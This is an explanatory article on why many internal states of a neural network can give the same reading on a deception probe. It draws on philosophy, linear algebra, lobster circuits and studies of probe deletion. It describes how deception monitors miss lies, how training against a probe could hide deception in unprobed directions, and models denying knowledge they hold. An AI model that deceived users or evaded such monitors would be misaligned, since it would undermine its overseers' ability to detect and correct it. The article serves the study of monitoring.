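# Multiple realizability: why many internal states satisfy a single detector reading

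## What is a detector reading, and what is multiple realizability?

Multiple realizability is the idea that the same state or property can exist in many physically different forms. Philosophers of mind took it up in the 1960s, in an argument about whether pain is simply a state of the brain. In AI safety research, the idea now also applies to detectors, which are programs that examine the inside of a neural network and return a number or a verdict, for instance on whether the network is deceiving its user. Most such detectors read only a small part of what the network computes, so many different internal states produce the same detector output. The network may be deceiving its user in some of those states and not in others.

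### Activations, directions and probes

A large language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes each token through a stack of several dozen layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand, which the next layer takes as its input. This list, called an activation, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. An activation's component along a direction of length one is the dot product of the two, a single number found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they do, often find that the component along some direction tracks a recognisable concept.

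A linear probe makes use of this. It has one weight for each entry of the activation h, computes the weighted sum

D(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

and compares the result with a threshold. The weights w are themselves a direction, the one direction to which the probe responds.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a typical method to train a probe to detect deception. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, about 200 short factual statements as though the model had written them. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The reply has the same words in both cases, so any difference between the activations has to come from the instruction. They recorded activations at layer 20, leaving out the last five tokens of every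 reply so that the probe could not just learn whether the finished statement was true. Then they fitted the weights that best separated the two groups of activations.

Gradient descent is the standard way to find weights of this sort. A loss function measures how badly the current weights do the job. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Language models are trained the same way, but with billions of weights instead of a few thousand.

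There are other ways to find a direction. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Whichever method is used, running the finished probe takes very little computation, because the network has already computed the activation and only one dot product per reply remains. Google has added probes to production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

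The threshold matters as much as the direction. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four open models, sets it so that the probe flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions. This keeps false alarms down but can make the probe miss many lies. In one of the benchmark's datasets, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they demonstrably can answer. Al Zami and colleagues tested a standard deception probe on these denials in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. At layer 20 the probe scores 0.12, so it mostly ranks lies as more honest than honest replies. At the middle layer, a probe of the same design ranks the lies well but flags none of them at the 1% threshold, so its user would conclude that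 no deception is present in any of them.

### The property and the reading

Saying that a deception probe measures deception blurs the distinction between a property, a detector and a reading. The property is what the user wants to know about, which is whether the model is deceiving someone. The detector is the function D, and the reading is the output of D for one particular activation. Al Zami and colleagues follow Liars' Bench in counting a statement as a lie when the model asserts something it believes to be false, and they take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition does not mention weights, layers or directions, so any link between the property and the reading has to be established empirically. The probe's builders do this on their training examples and then hope the link holds elsewhere.

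A probe often does not track the concept it was built to detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran eight earlier probes on data that separate truth from some other concept. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct reply is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one is in square brackets, "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should favour the first reply, while a probe that tracks obedience to instructions will favour the second. Two further tests separate truth from how likely the model was to produce the reply, and from the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

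*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a simple reason why this happens. If the true answer is also the one the prompt asks for in every training example, the labels for "true" and "as prescribed" are identical, so a probe trained on one is the same as a probe trained on the other. Only cases where the model follows an instruction to give a false answer can show which of the two the probe tracks. The paper describes two probes that were both perfect on new examples of the kind they were trained on. On a new kind of trial, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, where 1 is perfect.

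Detectors can raise false alarms as well as miss deception. Natarajan and colleagues note that earlier probes of the same type often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. But a false alarm at least prompts someone to look, whereas people usually stop checking after a clean reading, so clean readings deserve more attention.

All of these errors arise in networks that nobody trained to produce them. Training against a detector is a different situation. Here the developer adds the reading to the loss on which the network itself trains:

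total loss = task loss + λ · D(h)

where λ sets how heavily the reading counts. Gradient descent now changes the network's weights so as to lower the reading as well as to do the task. The hope is that the model stops deceiving. But the reading would also fall if the model went on deceiving with activations to which the probe does not respond, and the formula rewards both outcomes equally, since it contains D(h) and has no term for deception itself. The developer can keep the probe fixed throughout (a frozen probe) or train a new one on the changed network (a refitted probe). Interest in the method is current. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a paper on probes that look for users seeking help with hacking, proposes to study whether probe scores can serve as a training signal, and leaves open how well probes would hold up under such use.

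### States that share a reading

All the internal states that give the same reading c form a level set of the detector, {h : D(h) = c}. These states can be very different from each other, as a made-up example with three numbers instead of several thousand shows. Suppose the probe's weights are (2, 1, 0). The activation (1, 2, 5) gives 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and the activation (2, 0, −7) gives 4 + 0 + 0 = 4. The third entry doesn't affect the reading because its weight is 0, and the changes in the first two cancel.

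Human colour vision works in much the same way. Light arriving at the eye has a spectrum, an amount of energy at every visible wavelength, and a full description of it takes a great many numbers. Most people have three types of cone cell in the retina. Each type responds to a broad band of wavelengths, and its response is a weighted sum:

response of cone type i = ∫ S(λ) · sᵢ(λ) dλ, for i = 1, 2, 3

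where λ now stands for wavelength, S for the spectrum and sᵢ for the sensitivity of that cone type. The integral is the continuous version of the dot product above, so the retina acts as a linear detector with three directions. Two lights with different spectra can produce the same three numbers, and then they look identical. Such lights are metamers. Colour screens depend on them, since a screen imitates the colours of the world with mixtures of red, green and blue.

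Two metamers share some properties but not others. A mixture of pure red and pure green light, in the right proportions, looks exactly like the yellow of a sodium street lamp. The three numbers determine how the light looks to a person, but not whether it contains the wavelength that sodium emits. The lamp's light contains that wavelength and the mixture doesn't, as a prism would show. Deception resembles wavelength content in this respect, because its definition doesn't refer to the probe.

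### Multiple realizability in philosophy

Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) gives the modern definition, on which a cognitive kind or process is multiply realizable if it has, or could have, more than one relevantly different physical realizer. For example, one might think that the hippocampus realizes memory in humans, while structures called mushroom bodies realize it in bees.

The multiple realizability thesis began as an objection to the identity theory of the 1950s and 1960s, which held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain despite having quite different nervous systems, and that a robot or a Martian with nothing like a brain could conceivably feel it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents the argument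 with two premises: distinct physical kinds can realise at least some mental kinds, and a mental kind realised by distinct physical kinds cannot be identical to any one of them. The conclusion is that at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. Putnam's argument also helped the case for functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. On that view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and leads to crying out, nursing the wound and so on.

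In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument from mind-brain identity to the reduction of psychology and other "special sciences" to physics. Classic reduction needs laws that link each psychological kind to a physical kind. If pain has many realisers, the physical side of such a law becomes a long list joined by "or", and Fodor thought it very unlikely that this list would be a kind in physics. He accepted that each individual pain is a physical event and claimed only that the categories of psychology and physics do not match.

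A standard objection asks whether the supposed realisers differ in any way that matters. Lawrence Shapiro illustrated it in 2000 with corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not count as different realisations, and neither do a steel one and an aluminium one, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. If two devices do differ in how they remove corks, Shapiro argues, few laws will hold of both beyond the trivial one that each removes corks, so there is little reason to call them one kind. He concludes that the claim of multiple realisation fails in both cases. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had made a related argument the year before. They said that philosophers sort mental states coarsely and brain states finely, so it is no surprise that they find many brain states for each mental state.

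### From minds to neural networks

The first half of Shapiro's objection is much weaker when applied to detectors. If two activations differ only in a way that no later layer uses, a metaphysician may refuse to count them as separate realisations, just as with corkscrews in two colours. But a probe can be sensitive to that unused difference, in which case it flags one activation and passes the other, even though the deception is the same in both. The second half is harder to answer. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten deception datasets and found that a general-purpose baseline averaged an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.689. Picking the best probe for each dataset after the fact, from a set that each targeted one type of deception, raised the average to 0.797. This could mean that deception is a single property with several realisations inside the model, or it could equally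 mean, following Shapiro, that bluffing, concealment and white lies are different properties that share a word. The choice between these interpretations affects what a negative reading from any one probe could be expected to rule out.

Putnam began with a shared property and asked whether its realisers differed, whereas the user of a detector begins with a shared reading, knows that the states behind it differ, and needs to find out whether they share the property the detector is meant to detect. If P is the set of states in which the model is deceiving someone, the worry is that some states in P give a clean reading. A large level set does not establish this by itself, since every state in P might lie above the threshold, however many honest states lie below it.

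Al Zami and colleagues describe a case close to this worry. On Llama, they compared lies and honest denials that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer, none of the directions derived from role-play separated the two better than random directions can. Another direction, built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, did separate them on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. The honest and dishonest states therefore differed in a way that the role-play directions barely detected. But the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so some of the separation may reflect the topic rather than the lie.

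The philosophical term entered this discussion in late 2025 through a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety. Farr, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, argue that interpretability relies on two assumptions: that the structure of networks will stay stable as they grow more capable, and that this structure will remain a guide to what they do. They challenge the second assumption by citing a 2024 study in which harmful behaviour persisted while monitors of internal states showed no sign of it, and a 2023 study in which networks compensated for layers that the experimenters had disabled. They infer that many distinct activation patterns can represent harmfulness, including some within the range of benign ones, and they call this the multiple realizability of neural computations. They think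 better monitoring will not fully solve the problem. They see a limit on predicting a system's behaviour from its causal parts, and expect this limit to become more serious as networks get larger.

That conclusion goes well beyond the two studies, which show that alternatives exist in particular networks and for particular kinds of monitor. A general limit would also have to apply to detectors that read far more of the activation, or that track how later layers use it. Some failures also have a more ordinary cause, the probe's training data. Von Klinski and colleagues found that all eight existing probes tracked the wrong thing in at least one test. They then trained another linear probe on simple facts, with added examples in which the true answer breaks an instruction, and it passed all three tests.

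## How many internal states share one reading?

Farr, Prasad and colleagues argued from experiments on particular networks that many different activations can represent the same thing. Part of their argument holds without experiments, because a detector that reduces several thousand numbers to one or ten must return the same reading for many activations. Linear algebra gives the number of dimensions those activations fill.

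### Linear detectors

If a probe with direction w₁ returns the reading c₁ for an activation h with d entries, then h satisfies one equation, w₁ · h = c₁. We can choose all but one of the entries freely and solve for the remaining one, as long as its weight isn't zero. The level set therefore has dimension d − 1. For the three-number example above, with weights (2, 1, 0) and a reading of 4, it is the plane 2h₁ + h₂ = 4.

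A second probe adds a second equation. With weights (0, 1, 1), it returns 7 for the activation (1, 2, 5) and −7 for (2, 0, −7), although both give 4 on the original probe. The activations that give 4 on the original probe and 7 on the new one form a line, (1 + t, 2 − 2t, 5 + 2t) for any number t, so the two equations together remove two of the three dimensions. A second probe with weights (4, 2, 0) would have removed no further dimension, because its reading is always double the original one. An added probe removes a dimension only if its direction is not a weighted sum of the directions already in use.

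In general, a detector that reads k directions can be written as D(h) = Wh, where the rows of the matrix W are those directions. If h₀ gives some reading, then h₀ + v gives the same reading exactly when Wv = 0. When the k rows are independent, the solutions v form a space of dimension d − k, whatever the reading is. Any displacement splits into a part inside the detector's row space, which is the span of the rows of W, and a part at right angles to it. Only the part inside can change the reading.

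Language models with several billion weights often have activations of 4096 numbers. A detector that reads one direction in such an activation leaves 4095 dimensions free, and one that reads ten independent directions leaves 4086. A detector would need to read 2048 independent directions to fix half of the dimensions.

### Random displacements

Far more states lie close to a level set than on it, and they give nearly the same reading, because a random displacement in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction.

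Suppose a displacement u has length r and is equally likely to point in any direction, and the probe's direction w has length one. If we choose the coordinate axes so that w lies along the first, the change in the reading is u₁. The squared entries of u add up to r², and no axis is special, so each squared entry averages r²/d. The typical change in the reading is the square root of that, r/√d. With d = 4096, this is r/64, and a displacement with that component along w makes an angle of about 89.1 degrees with w.

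The same argument applies to several directions. A ten-dimensional row space contains on average 10/4096, or about 0.24%, of the squared length of u.

| Independent directions | Free dimensions (d = 4096) | Average share of squared length in the row space | Typical share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4095 | 0.024% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 4086 | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3996 | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| 1000 | 3096 | 24.4% | 49.4% |

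If a probe's readings for honest and deceptive replies differ by 5 units, a displacement of length 5 along w closes the gap. A random displacement needs a length of around 320 to change the reading by as much, and half the time the change is in the wrong direction.

The r/64 figure depends heavily on the assumption that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the displacements have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, a unit vector w captures the share wᵀΣw / tr(Σ) of their average squared length, where tr(Σ) is the total variance. This share equals 1/d when the variance is the same in every direction. A probe along a high-variance direction captures more, possibly much more. Training also does not move activations at random, so r/64 is a baseline for random changes and does not predict the effect of training.

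### Nonlinear detectors

Some detectors are small neural networks and others measure distances, so their readings are not weighted sums. For these the count works one neighbourhood at a time. Let D turn an activation with d entries into k readings, and let J(h) be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the k readings at h. For a small displacement v,

D(h + v) ≈ D(h) + J(h)v

so near h the detector behaves like a linear one whose directions are the rows of J(h). If these rows are independent, the displacements that leave the readings unchanged, to a first approximation, fill d − k dimensions. The regular value theorem, a standard result in differential topology, makes the statement exact. A reading c is regular if J(h) has k independent rows at every activation h that gives c. The level set of a regular reading is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension d − k.

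Suppose a user puts one probe on each of 32 layers. Each layer computes its activation from the one before, so if the activations for all other tokens stay fixed, all 32 readings are functions of the activation at the earliest probed layer. Most of these functions are nonlinear, but at a regular reading they still leave 4096 − 32 = 4064 dimensions of that activation free.

By Sard's theorem, the irregular readings of a sufficiently smooth detector have zero volume among all possible readings, but a clean reading may be one of them. Consider a detector that measures the squared distance between h and the average activation μ on ordinary inputs, D(h) = |h − μ|². A reading of 9 corresponds to a sphere of radius 3, which has 4095 dimensions, as expected for a regular reading. A reading of 0 corresponds to the single point μ. The gradient 2(h − μ) is zero there, so the reading is irregular and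 the dimension count does not apply. The same thing can happen with any smooth detector that has a lowest reading, because its gradient is zero wherever it reaches that reading. Linear probes do not have this problem, because their readings have no lower limit.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This function has a corner at zero, but the theorem requires a smooth function. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) replaces regularity with a condition called transversality and proves that almost every choice of weights satisfies it. The boundaries where the network's neurons switch on or off then have one dimension fewer than the input space. A ReLU detector can still return the same reading across a whole region, so all d dimensions are free there. A detector with a single output can do this for only finitely many readings, but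 zero is often one of them.

### The count with finite precision

Computers store each entry of an activation with a limited number of bits, so the number of possible states is finite. Suppose each of the 4096 entries can take 16 values, which is coarser than usual practice. This gives 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 2^16384 states, a number with 4,933 digits. An 8-bit reading has 2⁸ = 256 possible values. If each value were shared by fewer than 2^16376 states, there would be fewer than 2⁸ × 2^16376 = 2^16384 states in total. So at least one reading is shared by 2^16376 or more states.

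This argument holds even if the detector is nonlinear, not smooth, or a huge neural network that uses all 4096 entries of the activation. A reading would need at least 16,384 bits, as many as the activation has, to be different for every state.

Because it is so general, the guarantee covers at least one reading but doesn't identify which one. A detector could return 200 for nearly every state and 0 for a single state. If 0 is the clean reading, only one state produces it. The dimension count for linear probes is stronger in this respect, because every reading has an equally large level set.

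Most of the 2^16384 states also never occur, because a network with fixed weights produces only the activations that some input leads to. With a vocabulary of 2^17 (131,072) tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, there are 2^1700 possible prompts, so there are at most 2^1700 different activations at the last token. Even so, if those activations are all different, at least 2^1692 of them share the same 8-bit reading.

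### Verdicts leave more free than readings

Users usually act on a detector's verdict, not the number behind it. A linear probe with threshold t gives a clean verdict to every activation with D(h) < t, which includes every level set below the threshold. Together these level sets fill one side of a hyperplane, a region with all 4096 dimensions. From any state in that region, a small enough step in any direction, even along w, leaves the verdict clean. In the finite version, a verdict is one bit, so at least one of the two verdicts covers 2^16383 or more states.

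Adding probes that give only verdicts can shrink the set of matching states, but it doesn't reduce the set's dimension as adding exact readings does. Suppose a user runs ten probes and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold. If the ten directions are at right angles and all the boundaries pass through the centre of a ball of activations, they cut the ball into 2¹⁰ = 1024 equal pieces. The clean region, where no probe exceeds its threshold, is one of these pieces. It has 1/1024 of the ball's volume but still has 4096 dimensions, whereas ten exact readings would have left 4086. In practice the clean region is likely to be larger, since users set thresholds high enough to keep false alarms rare, as Liars' Bench does.

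### Counting weights

When a developer trains a network against a detector, the weights change, and with them the activations on every input. The count carries over. Let θ stand for the network's P weights and h_θ(x) for the activation they produce on input x. Fixing k readings on each of n inputs gives the equations

D(h_θ(xᵢ)) = cᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

which amount to nk conditions on P unknowns. Where these equations are regular and have a solution, P − nk dimensions remain free, and more remain if some of the equations only repeat others.

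Cooper (2018) proved a result of this form in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* for networks that fit their training data exactly. Suppose a network has smooth activation functions, one output, and P weights, and is trained on n examples, with P greater than n. Let H be the function that maps the weights to the list of n errors. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, so it is zero exactly when H is zero. If zero is a regular value of H, the weights that fit the data perfectly form a smooth surface of dimension P − n. If it isn't, Sard's theorem guarantees a regular value as close to zero as one likes, and shifting the training targets by that value makes zero a regular value. With k outputs, the dimension becomes P − nk.

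The proof also shows why regularity matters. The single equation "the loss is zero" is equivalent to n separate equations, so counting it as one would wrongly give P − 1 free dimensions. That count fails because zero is the loss's lowest value, where its gradient vanishes.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. Cooper constructs one for networks that use a particular kind of activation function and have at least as many neurons in the last hidden layer as there are training examples. In a later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects solutions to appear at much smaller widths but doesn't prove it. Some sets of detector readings are impossible. No weights will make a detector that outputs probabilities return 1.2, or make identical inputs give different readings.

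*Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for moving around in the space of solutions. The method treats a trained network as a particle at a minimum of the loss surface, pushes it in a random direction, and lets simulated gravity and friction bring it to rest at another minimum. Starting from a network that fits seven data points, the method found networks that all pass through those points but make quite different predictions elsewhere. Similarly, networks that give the same probe readings on the n inputs a developer checks can give different readings on other inputs.

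Ten readings on each of a million inputs impose ten million conditions, so a network with nine billion weights would keep 8.99 billion free dimensions. But the developer also wants the network to keep doing its job. If the final activation, from which the model computes its output, has to stay the same for every token in some body of text, each token adds 4096 conditions, and about 2.2 million tokens use up all nine billion dimensions. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so P − nk becomes negative long before the end of the training data and no longer guarantees any free dimensions. Some freedom may well survive, because the conditions are surely not all independent.

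Some freedom in a network's parameters remains no matter how much data is collected. In a plain ReLU network, one can double all the weights leading into a hidden neuron, along with its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input), and halve the weights leading out, without changing the network's output for any input. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, found that the amount of this freedom varies with the parameter settings. One of their examples has one input, two hidden neurons, one output and seven parameters. For some settings, five numbers describe the function that the network computes (the positions of two bends, two slopes and a height), which leaves two dimensions free. For other settings, one hidden neuron no longer contributes, so two numbers describe the function and five dimensions are free.

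These changes preserve the network's output but not necessarily the reading. Doubling the weights into a neuron doubles its activation, which changes the reading of any frozen probe that uses that neuron. A refitted probe could compensate by halving its weight on that neuron. Srinivas argues more generally, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, that an invertible transformation can make a network's features unrecognisable without changing what the network does.

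### Counting explanations of a small network

The dimension count gives the size of a set without listing its members. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed the members for a related problem. They asked whether the standard tests in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned, single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

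One common approach starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. An interpretation treats activations above a cutoff as 1 and those below it as 0, and is valid if the results match the gate. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

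The opposite approach starts from a logical formula for XOR and searches for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. To test a match, researchers record those neurons' values on one input, insert them into a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas, and both passed perfectly. There were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

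As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the formula approach. No network had only one circuit interpretation. These figures are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates. This fits the idea that a network with less spare capacity has fewer explanations.

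All of these counts hold the trained weights, the behaviour and the tests fixed, and vary only the explanation. The 45,543 interpretations describe the same activations, so the number does not directly measure how many internal states share a reading. But the two problems have the same structure, because passing the tests corresponds to the reading, and the explanations that pass make up its level set.

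Some of the explanations hardly differ, so Shapiro's point about corkscrews applies here too. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Two of these differ only in the gate at the output neuron, and the two gates disagree only when both incoming values are 0, which never happens on XOR inputs. Counting only explanations that make different predictions about the network would give a smaller number, though the two formulas above do describe different intermediate steps.

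*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The input and output alone are consistent with three explanations: the output depends on A alone, on B alone, or on both. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable, but intervening on the neurons does help. If X is 0 and an experimenter sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the one that uses only A. In general, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit, just as adding probes can only shrink a level set. Choosing which tests to add is hard, especially in a large network where backup pathways may operate only in some contexts.

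### Counting circuits with the same rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) made a count that is closer to the detector's problem, because the underlying states really do differ. They studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve activity that drives part of the stomach in lobsters and other crustaceans. In this rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. They wanted to know how precisely the connection strengths and cell properties have to be set for the rhythm to appear.

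The simulated circuit had three model neurons and seven connections. Each connection could take one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. Two of the neurons had five versions each and the third had six, all of which behaved realistically in isolation. Simulating all 20,250,000 combinations took several months on a cluster of computers.

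About 20% of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, and required a circuit to fall within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Across them, six of the seven connections took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in the animal.

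The 15 features are not independent constraints on the seven connection strengths, because all of them follow from six times (the period, the lengths of the three bursts, and the delays before two of them). With the neurons fixed, an exact match on six numbers would leave 7 − 6 = 1 dimension at a regular point. A circuit passes if each feature falls within a range, which works like a threshold, so all seven strengths can change a little in a circuit well inside the ranges and it will still pass. Tighter ranges reduce the number of circuits, but those that remain still vary widely. Prinz and colleagues picked three circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207, and most of the connections still varied over the full range.

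The simulations held fixed which cells connect to which, how quickly each type of connection acts, and the pool of 16 model neurons. A finer grid of connection strengths would have produced more circuits, and a wider range could have changed the 2.2%. The researchers cared about the shared output itself, so all 452,516 circuits have the property of interest by definition, whereas activations with the same reading on a deception probe may or may not share the property the probe is meant to detect.

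The simulations cannot show whether real lobsters differ this much from one another. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the electrical properties of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, re-examined the evidence and questioned whether a database of models is suited to answering such questions. Later simulations have reproduced the variety. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that, in a set of model circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters each spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

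## Can the property remain when the reading is clean?

Even a large level set may contain no activation that has the property. Suppose the property is that the first entry of the activation exceeds 3, and the probe reads that entry. The level set for a reading of 0 then has 4095 dimensions, but no activation in it has the property.

### The persistence condition

Let P again be the set of activations in which the property is present, and let C be the set of clean readings. For the argument to work, at least one activation must have the property and also give a clean reading:

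there is an h in P with D(h) in C

The persistence condition is that the property can remain when the reading is clean. It can hold when the level set, meaning the set of internal states that give the same reading, is small and fail when that set is large, so it needs separate evidence.

With a linear probe, one can look for such an activation directly. Take an h in P with a high reading, let the probe's direction w have length one, and compute

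h′ = h − (w · h − c)w

for some clean reading c. The new activation has reading c, and no smaller change achieves this, because all of the movement is along w. If h′ still has the property, the persistence condition holds. If it doesn't, the condition may hold anyway, since a further move at right angles to w could bring the property back without changing the reading.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. A network stores a bit y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first entry. Let y = 1 mean that the property is present. The activation (1, 1) then has a reading of 1. Setting its first entry to zero gives (0, 1), which has a reading of 0, the same as the activation (0, 0) for y = 0, although its second entry still stores y = 1. The level set for a reading of 0 is the line of points (0, t), and the second copy of y varies along it.

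Whether (0, 1) has the property depends on the kind of property. If the property is that the activation contains the information y = 1, the second copy is enough. If the property is something the network does, the answer depends on which copy the later layers use. The network behaves exactly as before if they use the second copy, and as though y were 0 if they use the first. Deception is closer to this second kind of property, because a model can represent that a statement is false without asserting the statement. So after forcing a reading to a clean value, we should test both whether a new probe can still find the information and whether the network still acts on it.

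### Deleting one direction

Interpretability researchers often train a probe, delete its direction from the activations while the network runs (the formula above with c = 0), and measure how much the network's task performance drops. They take a large drop as evidence that performance depends on the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both inferences assume that the deletion removed the property from the layer.

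Jiang tested that assumption by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion. Most of the networks were small, with four layers and activations of 128 numbers, and each learned one of three artificial tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at every position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In Dyck-2, it reads two types of bracket and reports how many are currently open. In S₃, it tracks the order of three objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. Jiang used five architectures: the transformer, which most language models use, two versions of Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token, and two older recurrent networks. Jiang trained each combination of task and architecture from four random starts, for a total of 60 runs.

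After the deletion, the refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs, and only one of the other two fell far short. In the first layer of the Dyck-2 transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In the last layer of the Parity Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. For tasks with more than two possible answers, a probe has several directions, and deleting its whole row space made no difference either.

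In the real networks, deleting the direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third on Dyck-2, even though a new probe could still read the answer perfectly. On Parity and S₃, the reduction was between 0 and 4.9%. The two-copy example can produce both patterns, depending on which copy the later layers use, although Jiang does not claim that the real networks work this way.

The Parity result is more useful here than the Dyck-2 result because both the information and the behaviour survive when the reading is constant. After the deletion, the original probe gives the same reading for every input, but the network still tracks parity almost as well as before. The Dyck-2 experiment shows only that the information survives.

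A drop near zero can also occur because the activations barely vary along the probe's direction. This may happen when a probe trained on standardised entries gives large weights to entries that hardly vary. In a larger Mamba that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random direction, so deleting it caused a drop of only 0.02%. That result does not show whether the network needed the property.

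### Deleting directions until no linear probe works

If one deletion isn't enough, the obvious next step is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors to which it does not respond. This deletes every direction it reads.
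3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

Each new classifier's directions are at right angles to those of all earlier classifiers. For a yes-or-no property, each round deletes one direction, so n rounds leave at least d − n of the original d dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues first used INLP to remove gender from word embeddings (vectors that represent individual words). A linear classifier initially distinguished the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%.

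Amnesic probing applies the same deletion inside a working network and measures the effect on its behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT, an early language model from Google, and measured the effect on word prediction. The method has two controls. One deletes an equal number of random directions, since any large deletion does some harm. The other supplies the deleted labels as extra inputs and retrains the final part of the network, to check that the missing labels alone account for the harm.

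Removing coarse part-of-speech categories (noun, verb and so on) required deleting 264 directions and lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could also read whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this property required deleting 36 directions and left BERT's accuracy slightly higher than before. BERT was apparently not using this information at that layer, even though it was in the activation.

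Jiang applied INLP to the small networks and measured relative accuracy loss, which is the fall in accuracy divided by how far the network was above chance. On Parity and S₃, deleting one direction had barely reduced accuracy, but deleting the full set produced a loss of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations. Deleting random sets of the same size produced a loss of at most 0.039. So the networks did depend on the information that the probes were reading, but could get it from other directions when one was missing.

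In the tenth combination, Mamba on Parity, the average loss was 0.46. One of its four runs is especially relevant to the persistence condition because the network still solved the task with no loss after INLP stopped at 23 directions, when a new probe scored 0.514 (chance is 0.5). This was the last layer, so everything that determined the output had to pass through the activation. Some usable trace of the answer must have survived in a form that the linear probes missed. This is only one run, and Jiang cautions against treating the combination as special because results varied so much between runs.

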